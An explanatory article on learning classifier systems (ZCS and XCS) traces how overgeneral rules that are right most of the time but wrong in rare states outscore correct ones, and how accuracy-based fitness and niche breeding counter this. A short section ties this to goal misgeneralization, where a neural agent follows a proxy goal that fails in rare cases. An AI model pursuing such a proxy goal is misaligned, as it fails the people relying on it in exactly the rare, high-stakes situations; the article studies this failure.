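# Overgeneral rules as a model of behavior that fails only in rare situations

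## How a classifier system learns rules, and when a rule is overgeneral

A learning classifier system is a computer program that learns by trial and error which action to take in each situation. It stores what it learns as a population of rules of the form "if this situation, then this action." It adjusts each rule's score as it receives rewards, and it breeds new rules from the high-scoring ones with a genetic algorithm, a search method that imitates natural selection. Researchers have worked on such programs since the 1970s, and for much of that time they have had trouble with overgeneral rules. An overgeneral rule applies to several situations and gives the wrong action in at least one of them, though it may be right in nearly all the others.

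The smallest example is a machine that receives one signal at a time and faces two situations. Nine times in ten, the signal means that the way is clear and the machine should go. One time in ten, it means that something is in the way and the machine should stop. The rule "always go" applies every time and is right nine times in ten, but it fails in the one situation where a mistake does damage. Two narrower rules, "if clear, go" and "if blocked, stop," would do better. Whether the machine ends up with those two or with "always go" depends on how it scores rules and how it chooses which ones to copy.

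Researchers call each situation a state. After each action the environment returns a number, the reward, and the program's task is to find the actions that bring the most reward. In tasks with a right answer, the reward is usually 1000 for a correct action and 0 for a wrong one (Shoeleh, Majd and colleagues, 2015, *Knowledge Representation in Learning Classifier Systems*). The go-or-stop machine can use the same rewards.

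### Rules and the inputs they match

The program receives each state as a string of 0s and 1s. A rule's condition is a string of the same length made up of 0, 1 and the don't-care symbol #, which matches either digit. In an example from *A Brief History of Learning Classifier Systems* (Bull, 2014), the condition 1#1 matches only the inputs 101 and 111. A condition with k don't-care symbols matches 2^k inputs.

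The usual notation puts a colon between condition and action. If the machine receives 0 when the way is clear and 1 when something blocks it, the six possible rules are 0:go, 0:stop, 1:go, 1:stop, #:go and #:stop. The # matches either input, so #:go means "always go".

### One cycle of learning

ZCS, the "zeroth-level" classifier system that Stewart Wilson published in 1994, has about the simplest cycle in the field. *ZCS Redux* (Bull and Hurst, 2002) describes the cycle step by step and lists typical settings, including a population of 400 rules. Each rule has one score, its strength, which is a running estimate of the payoff that follows when the program uses the rule.

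Suppose that the population contains #:go, with strength 900, and a newer rule, 1:stop, with strength 600. The blocked signal arrives, so the input is 1. The program collects every rule whose condition matches the input into the match set, which here holds both rules. It then draws one of them at random, with chances in proportion to strength, so #:go has a chance of 900 in 1500, or 60%. Suppose the program draws #:go. All the matching rules that share its action form the action set, which here is #:go alone. The machine goes, hits the obstacle, and receives a reward of 0.

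Now the program corrects the strength of the rule it used:

s ← s + β(R − s)

Here s is the strength, R is the reward received, and β is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far one experience moves the estimate. With a typical β of 0.2, the strength of #:go falls from 900 to 900 + 0.2 × (0 − 900) = 720.

This penalty is sizable but temporary. The next clear signal brings a reward of 1000, which raises the rule's strength to 720 + 0.2 × (1000 − 720) = 776. Further clear signals raise it to 821, 857, 885 and 908. Five successes are therefore enough to undo the penalty, and on average nine occur between one blocked signal and the next.

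Over a long run, the strength s of #:go settles around the value where gains and losses cancel: 0.9 × β(1000 − s) + 0.1 × β(0 − s) = 0. The solution is s = 900 for any β. Strength is a moving average of reward that gives recent rewards more weight. With β at 0.2, a reward from ten uses ago counts about a tenth as much as the latest one. A rule that earns 900 every time therefore has about the same strength as one that earns 1000 nine times out of ten and nothing the tenth, so we can't distinguish them by strength alone.

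ZCS complicates this picture in two ways. First, each rule in an action set gives up the fraction β of its strength, and ZCS then divides β times the reward equally among the set's rules. The formula above therefore describes the set's total strength, which is the strength of a single rule only when the set contains just one. Second, ZCS taxes rules that matched the input but had a different action from the chosen one. At the typical rate of 0.1, the strength of 1:stop drops from 600 to 540. The tax is meant to steer the program toward its stronger rules, and over many cycles it does, but in this cycle it weakens the correct rule because the wheel chose the other one.

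### How the program breeds and deletes rules

On each step the program may also run its genetic algorithm, typically with a one-in-four chance. The algorithm draws two parent rules by the same roulette wheel, again in proportion to strength, and copies them. It may then cross the copies over by cutting both at the same random point and swapping the tails. Bull and Kovacs (2005), in *Foundations of Learning Classifier Systems*, give the example of 000:000 and 111:111, which become 001:111 and 110:000 when the cut comes after the second position. Finally, the algorithm mutates the copies by giving each symbol a small chance, 0.002 in the typical ZCS settings, of changing into another. One mutation can therefore turn a copy of a good rule into an overgeneral one. For example, if the 0 in a copy of 0:go changes to #, the result is #:go.

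The population has a fixed size, so two new rules replace two old ones. ZCS also picks the rules to delete by a roulette wheel, with each rule's chance proportional to one divided by its strength. If a population held three rules, with strengths 900, 600 and 300, their chances in each draw for a parent would be 50%, 33% and 17%. Their chances in the first draw for deletion would be 18%, 27% and 55%.

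The program also creates a new rule when no existing rule matches an input or when the matching rules are weak. It copies the input into the rule's condition, changes each digit to # with probability 0.33, and picks an action at random. For a one-digit input like the machine's, about a third of the rules created this way match every input from the start.

None of these steps records which states a rule handles well, so the genetic algorithm selects rules by strength alone. Reproduction adds a further bias toward general rules. Each parent in ZCS passes half of its strength to its offspring and has to earn it back. Bull reports that this kind of reduction can favor more general rules, since they match more often and so recover sooner. The go-or-stop machine shows how large the difference can be. If #:go is halved from 900 to 450, eight clear signals in a row bring it back above 900. If a mature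 1:stop is halved from 1000 to 500, it also needs eight rewarded uses to pass 900, but its signal comes only once in ten steps, so the recovery takes eighty steps or more. During that time it is the weaker rule, so it is less likely to reproduce and more likely to be deleted.

A genetic algorithm usually looks for one best solution, but a classifier system needs a set of different rules that together cover the task. Bull and Kovacs describe a 1989 model by Smith and Valenzuela-Rendón that tracked all eighteen possible rules with two-digit conditions and one-digit actions on three small problems. A standard genetic algorithm failed to keep the full set of rules needed for any of the problems. It drifted toward the rules that typically earned the most reward. When similar rules had to share their reward, much as they do in ZCS, complete sets survived in two of the three problems. In the third,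 crossing over useful rules kept producing useless ones.

### Correct, maximally general and overgeneral rules

The machine's six rules illustrate three types. A correct rule has the right action in every state it matches, as 0:go and 1:stop do. An incorrect rule, like 1:go, is wrong in every state it matches. An overgeneral rule, like #:go, matches several states and is wrong in at least one. #:stop is also overgeneral, but it is wrong nine times in ten, and a rule like that earns little reward and seldom lasts. *Rule Fitness and Pathology in Learning Classifier Systems* (Kovacs, 2004) builds a taxonomy on these three types. A correct rule is maximally general when changing any other symbol in its condition to # would make it wrong in some state. A classifier system should end up with maximally general correct rules, since they describe the task with the fewest rules. 0:go is already maximally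 general, because the only way to widen it is to make it #:go, which is overgeneral.

Bull defines the same terms by reward instead of by right and wrong. A maximally general rule covers as many states as possible in which its action brings the same reward, and an overgeneral rule covers so many that its reward varies. The two definitions usually pick out the same rules, but they differ when the right action brings different rewards in different states. If a correct "go" earned 3000 in one state and 1000 in another, a rule covering both would never choose a wrong action, but its reward would vary. Kovacs, Worthy and Spears (2001), in *Towards a Theory of Strong Overgeneral Classifiers*, argue that systems with different aims need different definitions. If a program breeds the rules that earn the most reward, a rule is overgeneral when its action is sometimes wrong. If it breeds the rules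 that predict their reward most accurately, as Wilson's later system XCS does, a rule whose reward varies is overgeneral even when its action is always right.

Many overgeneral rules do no lasting harm because better rules overtake them. With rewards of 1000 and 0, the strength of #:go stays around 900, while that of 1:stop rises toward 1000 if the rule survives long enough, so the correct rule can become the stronger one in the blocked state. Other rewards can reverse that order. Kovacs calls an overgeneral rule "strong" when it has more strength than a correct rule it competes with, and considers such rules the critical weakness of systems that breed rules by strength.

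### From Holland to Wilson

Overgeneral rules have been a central problem in the history of classifier systems. John Holland, better known for inventing the genetic algorithm, proposed classifier systems in 1976, and two years later he and Judith Reitman published the first working one, CS-1. According to Bull, CS-1 scored rules by how well they predicted reward. If a rule predicted more reward than the system received, the program cut the rule's score sharply, which lowered the scores of rules that were right in some states and wrong in others. CS-1 learned a small maze with seven locations, but it had difficulty maintaining more than a very few rules at once.

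In 1980 Holland revised the design so that each rule had a single number, strength, which recorded how much credit it had collected. A rule could now succeed by doing well on average. With hindsight, Bull considers this perhaps the most significant difference between the two systems, because it weakened the pressure for consistent behavior. The revised design became the standard for years, but it was complicated and hard to get working, and interest faded.

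Wilson's ZCS was an attempt to simplify it. Cliff and Ross (1995), in *Adding Temporary Memory to ZCS*, rebuilt ZCS from its description and replicated Wilson's results. They also found that it could not solve some tasks with longer chains of actions. Bull and Hurst report that Cliff and Ross attributed these failures to forms of overgeneralization. Also in 1995, Wilson introduced XCS, which returned to judging rules by their accuracy, and most later systems follow it. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Classifier Systems as Universal Approximators* (2026) extends a descendant of XCS whose rules predict continuous quantities, and each rule still has a prediction error, an accuracy and a fitness.

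### The multiplexer

A two-state example is enough to show what an overgeneral rule is, but it is a poor test of a learning program. The field's standard test is the multiplexer, a function that electrical engineers use to select one of several signals. In the 6-bit version, the first two digits are an address and the remaining four are data. The address is a binary number from 0 to 3, and the right answer is the data digit at that position, counting from zero. For the input 101101, the address is 10, which is binary for 2, and the data digits are 1, 1, 0 and 1. Digit 2 is 0, so the program receives a reward of 1000 for answering 0 and nothing for answering 1.

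There are 64 possible inputs and 1458 possible rules (three symbols in each of six positions, times two actions). Eight maximally general correct rules cover all 64 inputs without overlap, two for each address. The one that handles 101101 is 10##0#:0, which means "if the address is 2 and data digit 2 is 0, answer 0." Because the full solution has only eight rules, a researcher can check every rule in the trained population against it. The following table compares 10##0#:0 with four other rules that also match 101101 or a similar input. The last column is the average reward when all 64 inputs are equally common, as in the standard test, and the reward is not shared with other rules.

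| Rule | Inputs covered | Inputs where it is right | Average reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 101101:0 | 1 | 1 | 1000 |
| 10##0#:0 | 8 | 8 | 1000 |
| 1###0#:0 | 16 | 12 | 750 |
| ####0#:0 | 32 | 20 | 625 |
| ##000#:0 | 8 | 7 | 875 |

The first rule is correct but needlessly narrow. The third and fourth are overgeneral because they leave out part of the address, and they fail often enough that a program has many chances to detect the errors. The last rule is more like "always go." It ignores the address and answers 0 whenever data digits 0, 1 and 2 are all 0. This is always right for addresses 0, 1 and 2, but for address 3 the correct answer depends on the last data digit, so the rule is wrong for exactly one input, 110001. If that input came up less often than the rest, the rule's average reward would be closer to 1000.

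Wilson used the 6-bit and 11-bit multiplexers in 1987 to test BOOLE, a forerunner of ZCS, and multiplexers were later used to demonstrate XCS. Bull reports that in 1990 Bonelli and colleagues found that their improved version of BOOLE learned both multiplexers faster than the original and a neural network of the time did.

### The question for neural agents

Neural networks that learn from reward can fail in a way that, from the outside, looks much like the failure of an overgeneral rule. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) define goal misgeneralization as a failure in which an agent keeps its capabilities in a new kind of situation but pursues the wrong goal. "Goal" here describes behavior. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) specifies that the network need not represent a goal internally or desire to pursue one.

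*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) connects the failure to rare situations. A proxy goal is an unintended goal that calls for nearly the same behavior as the intended one during training. If training seldom includes situations in which the two goals call for different actions, an agent that follows the proxy earns almost as much reward as one that follows the intended goal, just as #:go earns most of what a perfect pair of rules would earn. A neural network has no list of rules to read or strengths to look up, but in a classifier system anyone can follow each update and deletion by hand. Classifier systems are therefore convenient for studying, step by step, how a learner of either kind settles on a rule that is wrong only in rare, important cases.

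## The two-state example: an unreliable rule that outscores a reliable one

When all correct actions earn the same reward, "always go" ends up weaker than "if blocked, stop." But it can end up stronger if the right action earns much less in one state than in another. Kovacs, Lanzi and colleagues (2000), in *Strength or Accuracy?*, analyze how such strong overgeneral rules form. Their smallest example has two states and two actions. No smaller example is possible, because an overgeneral rule needs one state in which it is right and another in which it is wrong.

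In state 0 the correct action is 0, which earns 1000. In state 1 the correct action is 1, which earns 200. Wrong actions earn nothing, and the two states are equally common. A rule's expected strength is the average of the rewards it earns in the states it matches. The last column of the table shows the expected strengths when both correct actions earn 1000.

| Rule | Reward in state 0 | Reward in state 1 | Expected strength | Expected strength with equal rewards |
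| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0:0 | 1000 | no match | 1000 | 1000 |
| 0:1 | 0 | no match | 0 | 0 |
| 1:0 | no match | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1:1 | no match | 200 | 200 | 1000 |
| #:0 | 1000 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| #:1 | 0 | 200 | 100 | 500 |

The problem arises in state 1, where 1:1 is always right but has a strength of 200, while #:0 is always wrong but has a strength of 500, all of it earned in state 0. If the rewards were equal, 1:1 would rise to 1000 and #:0 would stay at 500, so the reliable rule would be the stronger one.

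These averages assume that the program uses #:0 equally often in both states. If it picks actions by strength, it uses the rule more often in state 0, where 0:0 favors the same action. With one copy of each rule and a roulette wheel like ZCS's, but without reward sharing or the tax, the strength of #:0 settles around 590 instead of 500.

### When an overgeneral rule is strong

Let c be the reward that the overgeneral rule earns where it is correct, i the reward it earns where it is incorrect, and a the reward for the correct alternative in that second state. The overgeneral rule is strong when

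(c + i)/2 > a

In the example, (1000 + 0)/2 = 500, which is more than 200. If wrong actions get zero reward, the condition reduces to c > 2a, so the reward for one correct action has to be more than twice the reward for the other.

If all correct actions earn the same reward, then a equals c and the condition becomes i > c. A wrong action would have to be rewarded more than a right one, which is impossible in any sensible task. Strong overgeneral rules therefore require correct actions to earn different rewards in different states, which Kovacs calls a bias in the reward function.

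The two states need not be equally common. If the state where the overgeneral rule fails makes up a fraction q of all cases, the condition is

(1 − q)c + qi > a

Solving for q gives q < (c − a)/(c − i). In the two-state example the threshold is 800/1000, so #:0 outscores 1:1 whenever state 1 makes up less than 80% of cases.

The rarer the state, the smaller the reward bias needed for the overgeneral rule to outscore the correct one. When wrong actions earn nothing, c has to be more than twice a if the state comes up half the time. If it comes up one time in ten, c need only be about 11% larger than a, and at one time in a hundred, about 1% larger. When the rewards are equal, though, the correct rule has the higher expected strength however rarely its state appears. It can still be removed for other reasons, such as because it recovers strength slowly after reproducing.

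The go-or-stop machine, an invented example and not one of Kovacs's, shows what the condition means when the rare state is dangerous. Suppose going earns 100 when the way is clear and −1000 when it is blocked, which happens with probability q, and stopping always earns 0. The expected strength of "always go" is 100(1 − q) − 1000q, or 100 − 1100q. This is above 0, the strength of "if blocked, stop," whenever q is below 1/11.

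When one signal in ten is blocked, "always go" averages −10 and scores slightly below the stopping rule. If only one in twenty is blocked, it averages 45 and outscores the stopping rule, even though the two correct rules together would earn 95 per signal. The program doesn't detect this because it compares single rules. "If blocked, stop" has a strength of 0 because stopping earns 0, and it gets no credit for preventing a loss of 1000.

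With any finite penalty for a collision, "always go" is still the stronger rule if the way is blocked rarely enough. If the penalty is 10,000 instead of 1000, it is stronger whenever fewer than one signal in 101 means that the way is blocked. A reward of 100 for stopping when the way is blocked would work better, because both correct actions would then earn the same and the threshold would fall to zero.

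### How the correct rule loses its place

The most direct harm is to the choice of action. Suppose the population holds one copy of each of the six rules in the table, and state 1 arrives. The matching rules for action 0 have a total strength of 500, and those for action 1 have 200 + 100 = 300. Roulette-wheel selection would pick action 0, the wrong action, 62.5% of the time (500/800), and a program that always follows the strongest rule would pick it every time.

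The genetic algorithm then makes the imbalance worse. #:0 has 2.5 times the strength of 1:1, so it is 2.5 times as likely to become a parent. In ZCS, 1:1 is also 2.5 times as likely to be removed. Each new copy of #:0 adds another vote for the wrong action in state 1. Once the last copy of 1:1 is gone, ZCS will not create it from scratch, because #:0 already matches both inputs and is strong. The correct rule can return only through a chance mutation or crossover.

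Bull and Hurst modeled this process mathematically with a population of 400 rules. They used a similar two-state task with rewards of 3000 and 1000 for the best actions, in which the overgeneral rule #:0 averages 1504. When every rule received its full reward, the population converged on 0:0 alone. Both the correct rule for state 1 and the overgeneral rule died out because 0:0 received more reward than either.

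Their main result, however, is a reply to Kovacs. ZCS divides each reward among the rules in the action set, and Bull and Hurst argue that this fitness sharing can remove the advantage of a strong overgeneral rule. In Kovacs's example, if 250 rules share the reward of 1000 in state 0 and 50 rules share the reward of 200 in state 1, each rule receives 4. A copy of #:0 then earns 4 in one state and 0 in the other, which averages 2, so it is weaker than 1:1. The larger reward now supports more rules without making each one stronger. In the model with sharing, correct rules for both states survived and #:0 did not take over.

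This protection depends on the settings. Bull and Hurst raised the reward for the wrong action in state 1 from 8 to 800 and let strengths change gradually, as they do in ZCS. With a learning rate of 0.2, the model converged on the two correct rules, 0:0 and 1:1. At 0.8, where the latest reward counts for much more, #:0 took up more of the population than any correct rule for state 1. The results were the same when 398 of the initial 400 rules were general, although the run with a learning rate of 0.2 took longer.

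Rare rules also survive more easily in the model than they would in a real program. The model allows fractions of a rule, so a correct rule can fall to a hundredth of a copy and still recover. In a real population of 400, a single random draw can remove the last copy.

A learner that keeps a table with one entry for each action in each state avoids both harms. In Q-learning, a standard method of this kind, the table for Kovacs's example would have the entries 1000 and 0 for state 0, and 0 and 200 for state 1. In state 1, the learner compares 0 with 200 and takes the correct action. The 1000 for state 0 doesn't affect the comparison, and no entry can displace another. But the learner has to try each action in each state separately, and the table grows with the number of states. A classifier system uses # to avoid this, but # also lets a reward from one state influence the choice in another.

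### Discounting creates the same bias

In a task with a single step, a designer can prevent strong overgeneral rules by giving every correct action the same reward. This doesn't work when the program has to take several steps to reach a reward. Such programs usually discount future rewards, multiplying each reward by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. A correct action far from the goal is then worth less than one close to it, even if the task has only one reward.

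Suppose reaching the goal earns 100 and γ is 0.9. The final step is worth 100, and the correct step before it is worth 90. A wrong move that leaves the agent where it was, two steps from the goal, is worth 81. A rule that is right in the last state and wrong in the one before it therefore averages (100 + 81)/2 = 90.5. This is slightly more than the correct rule's 90, so the overgeneral rule is strong.

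The overgeneral rule outscores the correct one for every discount factor γ below 1. With a goal reward of 1, the overgeneral rule is worth (1 + γ²)/2 and the correct one is worth γ, a difference of (1 − γ)²/2. The margin is small for neighboring states, but it grows when the rule is right near the goal and wrong much farther away. Kovacs and colleagues conclude that all sequential tasks except trivial ones have biased values of this kind.

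### Breakdowns in a corridor

Cliff and Ross had run into the problem in ZCS several years before this analysis. They noticed that the program sometimes learned a maze well and then suddenly could no longer find the food. To find out why, they built Woods14, a winding corridor of 18 empty cells through a field of trees, with food at one end. A simulated animal starts each trial in a random cell, senses the eight cells around it, and tries to move into one of them. Each cell gives a different input, and only one of the eight moves leads toward the food.

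Cliff and Ross expected the task to be easy, but ZCS could not learn it reliably with Wilson's settings. They then tried shorter versions of the corridor. ZCS did well with six cells. With nine, its performance occasionally dropped for a while, and with ten, some of these drops returned it nearly to its starting level. In corridors of more than 11 cells, its worst performance was below that of an animal moving at random. In one run with 13 cells, after more than 8000 trials of learning, it did worse than random for about 500 trials in a row.

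Part of the cause was what Cliff and Ross call greedy classifier creation: rules for cells near the food multiply and push out rules for distant cells. In a 14-cell corridor, every trial passes through the cell next to the food, but if the animal moves perfectly, only one trial in 14 includes the farthest cell. Discounting adds to the imbalance, since with γ at 0.71, rules for the nearest cell receive about 85 times as much reward as those for the farthest. Cliff and Ross counted the rules matching each cell and found a disproportionate number near the food.

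If the last rule for a distant cell disappears, ZCS creates a new one with a random action, which has a one-in-eight chance of being right. If the action is wrong, the animal repeats a useless move until the rule's strength has fallen far enough for ZCS to try again, which can make one trial very long. But the trial ends only when the animal reaches the food, and by then ZCS has found a correct move for every cell on the way. The next trial should go well, so greedy creation alone does not easily explain hundreds of bad trials in a row.

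Cliff and Ross attribute the longer breakdowns to overgeneral rules. The animal should move south in the second cell from the food and north in the seventh. The inputs for the two cells differ in only four of their 16 digits, so a rule with four # symbols can match both and recommend south in each. With γ = 0.71 and a reward of 1000 for the food, moving south is worth 710 in the second cell. In the seventh, moving south leads away from the food and is worth about 65, compared with 128 for moving north. If the animal visited both cells equally often, the overgeneral rule would average about 387 before ZCS divides any rewards, three times the value of the correct rule for the seventh cell. The animal passes through the second cell more often, so the real average would be higher.

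When Cliff and Ross examined the 13-cell run during its breakdown, they found rules for moving the wrong way, or into a tree, in the cells beyond the seventh. These rules were too strong to be new and general enough to match cells nearer the food. Cliff and Ross then trained ZCS for 5000 trials on a corridor of four cells and checked which moves its rules would recommend in the full corridor. In eight of the 14 cells ZCS had never visited, rules learned near the food strongly recommended a wrong move. In the farthest cell, such a rule happened to be right.

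It is less clear what keeps a breakdown going. Cliff and Ross thought that ZCS needed many steps to weaken the strong overgeneral rules before it could create better ones, a process called covering. *Analysing Breakdowns in Performance in ZCS*, by González Hernández, re-examined their conclusions and identified covering as the fundamental mechanism that sustains the bad performance. On either account, a program can do well for thousands of trials while it has few good rules for the distant cells.

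The grid did not cause this problem. Cliff and Ross also tested ZCS in a continuous space, where the animal had to find an invisible reward by its position relative to a round obstacle. ZCS did better than random on average, but it again learned good sets of rules and then abruptly lost them.

ZCS shares rewards, so sharing did not prevent these failures at Wilson's settings. Bull and Hurst got much better results in the 18-cell corridor by doubling the population to 800 and raising the learning rate from 0.2 to 0.8. The animal then took around 20 steps to reach the food, against an optimum of 9.5. When they switched off the genetic algorithm and always chose the action with the highest total strength, performance became optimal. There were still fewer rules for distant cells, but the rules for the correct move had roughly equal strengths in every cell.

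Bull and Hurst conclude that the failures come from bad settings, which keep sharing from working properly, and not from overgeneral rules themselves. They show convincingly that a strength-based system can solve the corridor. But the learning rate that worked there, 0.8, is the same one that let the overgeneral rule dominate in their two-state model. They leave open how hard it is to find good settings for a new task.

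### Why a designer might still pay unequal rewards

Equal rewards would prevent strong overgeneral rules in single-step tasks, but a designer may have good reasons to make rewards unequal. In a reactor, for example, preventing a meltdown matters far more than getting an ordinary operating decision right. The designer can use larger rewards in the critical states to show the program which decisions matter most, and a strength-based system will tend to allocate more rules to those states.

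The risk depends on which state gets the larger reward. Suppose the reactor is in a dangerous state in one case out of a hundred, and shutting it down is correct only then. "Always shut down" is then rewarded one time in a hundred, so it becomes strong only if the reward for a correct shutdown is more than 100 times the reward for a correct ordinary action. If the ordinary action has the larger reward, a difference of about 1% is enough to make "always keep running" strong.

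A program can also benefit from remembering which actions are bad. A robot that has fallen down a flight of stairs should keep a rule predicting that driving forward there ends badly. A strength-based system tends to delete such a rule because it brings little or no reward, and the robot may later try the stairs again. In the two-state example, 0:1 and 1:0 have strengths of 0 and would be deleted first, although both predict their reward perfectly. XCS, which breeds rules for accurate predictions, can keep them, and it would rate #:0 as inaccurate because that rule's reward varies between 1000 and 0.

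## XCS: scoring rules by accuracy and letting them compete within niches

In a strength-based system, the rule 1:1 from the two-state example can disappear because it earns only 200 per use, even though it is never wrong. Wilson's XCS, introduced in 1995, protects such rules with two changes, which solve different problems and are both necessary. It bases a rule's fitness, which determines how often the rule reproduces, on how accurately the rule predicts its reward rather than on the size of the reward. It also makes rules compete for reproduction only with rules that apply in the same situation.

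### Fitness from prediction error

Each rule in XCS has a prediction p, which estimates the reward, an error ε, which estimates how far off the prediction usually is, and a fitness F. After the program acts and receives a reward r, it updates these numbers for every rule in the action set. Butz, Goldberg and colleagues, in *Problem Solution Sustenance in XCS*, write out the steps. The first two are

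p ← p + β(r − p)

ε ← ε + β(|r − p| − ε)

The prediction settles around the rule's average reward, as strength does when rules don't share rewards. The error is a moving average in the same way, but of the size of the rule's misses. XCS then converts the error into an accuracy, κ:

κ = 1 if ε ≤ ε0

κ = α(ε/ε0)^−ν otherwise

The error tolerance ε0 is the largest error at which a rule still counts as fully accurate. Common settings are ε0 = 10 for rewards of up to 1000, α = 0.1 and ν = 5. With these settings, a rule's accuracy drops from 1 to 0.1 when its error rises just past the tolerance, and each further doubling of the error divides the accuracy by 32. In *Accuracy Exponentiation in UCS and its Effect on Voting Margins*, Kovacs, Edakunni and Brown trace this formula through three successive versions, so early papers on XCS may give a different one.

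The last two steps compare each rule with the others in its action set:

κ′ = κn / (the sum of κn over the action set)

F ← F + β(κ′ − F)

Here n is the number of identical copies of the rule, which XCS stores as a single entry with a count. The relative accuracies κ′ in an action set add up to 1, so the total fitness shared among its rules is the same whether the set receives a reward of 200 or 1000.

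With these settings, the six rules of the two-state example score as follows if the program tries both actions equally often in both states.

| Rule | Prediction | Error | Accuracy κ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0:0 | 1000 | 0 | 1 |
| 0:1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1:0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1:1 | 200 | 0 | 1 |
| #:0 | 500 | 500 | 0.0000000003 |
| #:1 | 100 | 100 | 0.000001 |

The overgeneral rule #:0 still predicts more reward than 1:1 does, but its prediction now has almost no influence. To choose an action, XCS computes the fitness-weighted average of the matching rules' predictions for each action. In state 1, the rules for action 0 are 1:0, which predicts 0, and #:0, which predicts 500 but has almost no fitness, so the average is about 0. The average for action 1 is about 200, so XCS correctly picks action 1 when it chooses the action with the higher average.

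Accuracy also distinguishes between rules with similar strengths. "Always go," which earned 1000 nine times in ten and nothing the tenth time, had about the same strength as a rule that earned 900 every time. Both rules predict 900 in XCS. But "always go" is off by 100 nine times in ten and by 900 the tenth time, an average error of 180. This gives it an accuracy of about 0.00000005, compared with 1 for the rule that always earned 900.

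To choose correctly in state 1, XCS needs a rule that predicts no reward for the wrong action, action 0. Suppose that rule, 1:0, is missing from the population. When XCS tries action 0 in state 1, #:0 is then the only rule in the action set, so its relative accuracy there is 1, however bad its predictions are. XCS predicts a reward of 500 for action 0 and 200 for action 1, so it wrongly chooses action 0.

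XCS learns this by trying actions that look bad. Bull reports that XCS usually picks its action at random on half the trials. When it tries action 0 in state 1 and breeds from #:0, a mutation can change the # to 1 and produce 1:0. The new rule soon has an error near 0 and takes nearly all the fitness in that action set from its parent.

### Breeding within niches

ZCS draws parents from the whole population, so a rule for a low-reward state has to compete with rules for high-reward states. XCS draws both parents from the current action set, with chances in proportion to fitness. It still deletes rules from the whole population, and it is more likely to delete a rule that usually appears in large action sets. In the two-state example, only #:1 can compete with 1:1 to be a parent. However often #:0 is rewarded in state 0, it can't compete with 1:1 to be a parent, because the two rules recommend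 different actions and never share an action set.

Butz and colleagues calculated how many rules a niche keeps on average. Suppose a niche comes up in a fraction f of all steps and holds k of the population's N rules, and each step adds one rule to the niche that comes up and deletes one at random from the whole population. The niche gains a rule when it comes up and the deleted rule is from a different niche, which has probability f(1 − k/N). It loses a rule when a different niche comes up and the deleted rule is from this one, which has probability (1 − f)k/N. These probabilities are equal when k = fN.

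In XCS, the number of rules a niche keeps does not depend on its reward. If the two states are equally common and the program tries both actions equally often, each combination of state and action comes up a quarter of the time. In a population of 400, each niche then keeps about 100 rules, whether its reward is 1000, 200 or 0. By contrast, when rules share rewards as in ZCS, the correct action in state 0 supports about five times as many rules as the correct action in state 1.

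The number of rules in a niche still varies by chance. In the model it follows a binomial distribution, so the probability that a niche has no rules at a given moment is (1 − f)^N. If a niche comes up once in a hundred steps, a population of 400 rules has four in that niche on average, and none about 1.8% of the time. Butz and colleagues conclude that the effort needed to maintain a niche grows in proportion to 1/f, so a niche ten times rarer needs about ten times the population.

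Their experiments on the multiplexer matched the model almost perfectly. The multiplexer is a favorable case because its maximally general correct rules don't overlap. In a second task, the carry function, such rules overlap, and competition between them has effects that the basic model leaves out. The model also assumes that XCS creates a suitable rule as soon as an empty niche comes up. This happens only if no overgeneral rule already covers the niche, which is harder to guarantee when the niche is rare.

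XCS partly evens out the difference between common and rare niches by limiting how often the rules in each niche can breed. It runs the genetic algorithm in an action set only when the average time since the set's rules last took part in it exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 25 steps, rules in a niche that comes up every second step breed about once in 26 steps, while rules in a niche that comes up once in 100 steps breed every time it comes up. The common niche occurs 50 times as often as the rare one, but its rules breed only about four times as often.

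The idea of breeding within niches is older than XCS. Lashon Booker's GOFER, a classifier system from 1982, chose both parents from the match set so that it would not mix rules for very different situations. Booker later changed the program so that if too many of the matching rules had inconsistent rewards, it raised the fitness of the consistent ones and ran the genetic algorithm. Wilson also began by breeding rules within the match set, then moved breeding to the action set in 1998.

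Choosing parents from the same action set prevents crossover from combining one rule's condition with a different action, which can produce an overgeneral rule. Suppose action 1 earns a reward of 1000 in both states, while action 0 earns 3000 in state 0 and almost nothing in state 1. The rules 0:0 and #:1 are then both accurate, and both match in state 0. If the program crosses them between condition and action, it gets 0:1 and #:0, and #:0 is overgeneral.

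### Each change without the other

If XCS kept its niches but used strength as fitness, the rule 1:1 would survive in the two-state example, because it would compete only with #:1, whose strength is 100. But #:0, with a strength of 500, would reproduce more than 1:0, which has a strength of 0. In state 1 the program would then predict about 500 for action 0 and about 200 for action 1, so it would choose the wrong action despite having the correct rule. Kovacs studied a strength-based counterpart of XCS, called SB-XCS, and showed that strong overgeneral rules are fit there but not in XCS.

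Suppose the program scored rules by κ but drew parents from the whole population. The four accurate rules would all have a score of 1, and nothing would help a rule that became scarce, so chance would eventually remove some of them. CS-1 had a related problem, because its genetic algorithm tended to converge on a single general rule. According to Bull, this is why Holland and Reitman ran the algorithm separately for each of the program's two actions. Their mazes needed only one general rule for going left and one for going right, so two groups were enough.

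### Why general rules still spread

General rules spread in XCS because they enter more action sets, not because XCS rewards generality directly. In the 6-bit multiplexer, 101101:0 and 10##0#:0 are both perfectly accurate. When the input is 101101 and the program answers 0, both rules are in the action set and have the same chance to reproduce. The general rule also enters the action sets for seven other inputs, so it has more chances to reproduce than the specific rule. Deletion can remove either rule on any step, so the specific rule gradually disappears. Wilson called this the generalization hypothesis.

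Martin Butz, Tim Kovacs, Pier Luca Lanzi and Wilson put a number on the effect in 2004, and Bull gives their formula. The specificity of a rule is the fraction of its positions that contain a 0 or 1 instead of a #. If the average specificity in the population is s, the average in an action set is approximately

s / (2 − s)

The formula follows from the chance that a rule matches a random input. At any position, a # always matches, while a 0 or 1 matches half the time, so the chance of a match at one position is (1 − s) + s/2 = 1 − s/2. Among the positions that match, the fraction with a 0 or 1 is (s/2)/(1 − s/2) = s/(2 − s).

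If half of all positions in the population's rules are specific, only a third are specific in an average action set. The program copies rules from action sets but deletes them from the whole population, so the population becomes more general. Butz and his coauthors called this set pressure. In a population of 400 that breeds on every step, it initially lowers the average specificity by about 0.0008 per step.

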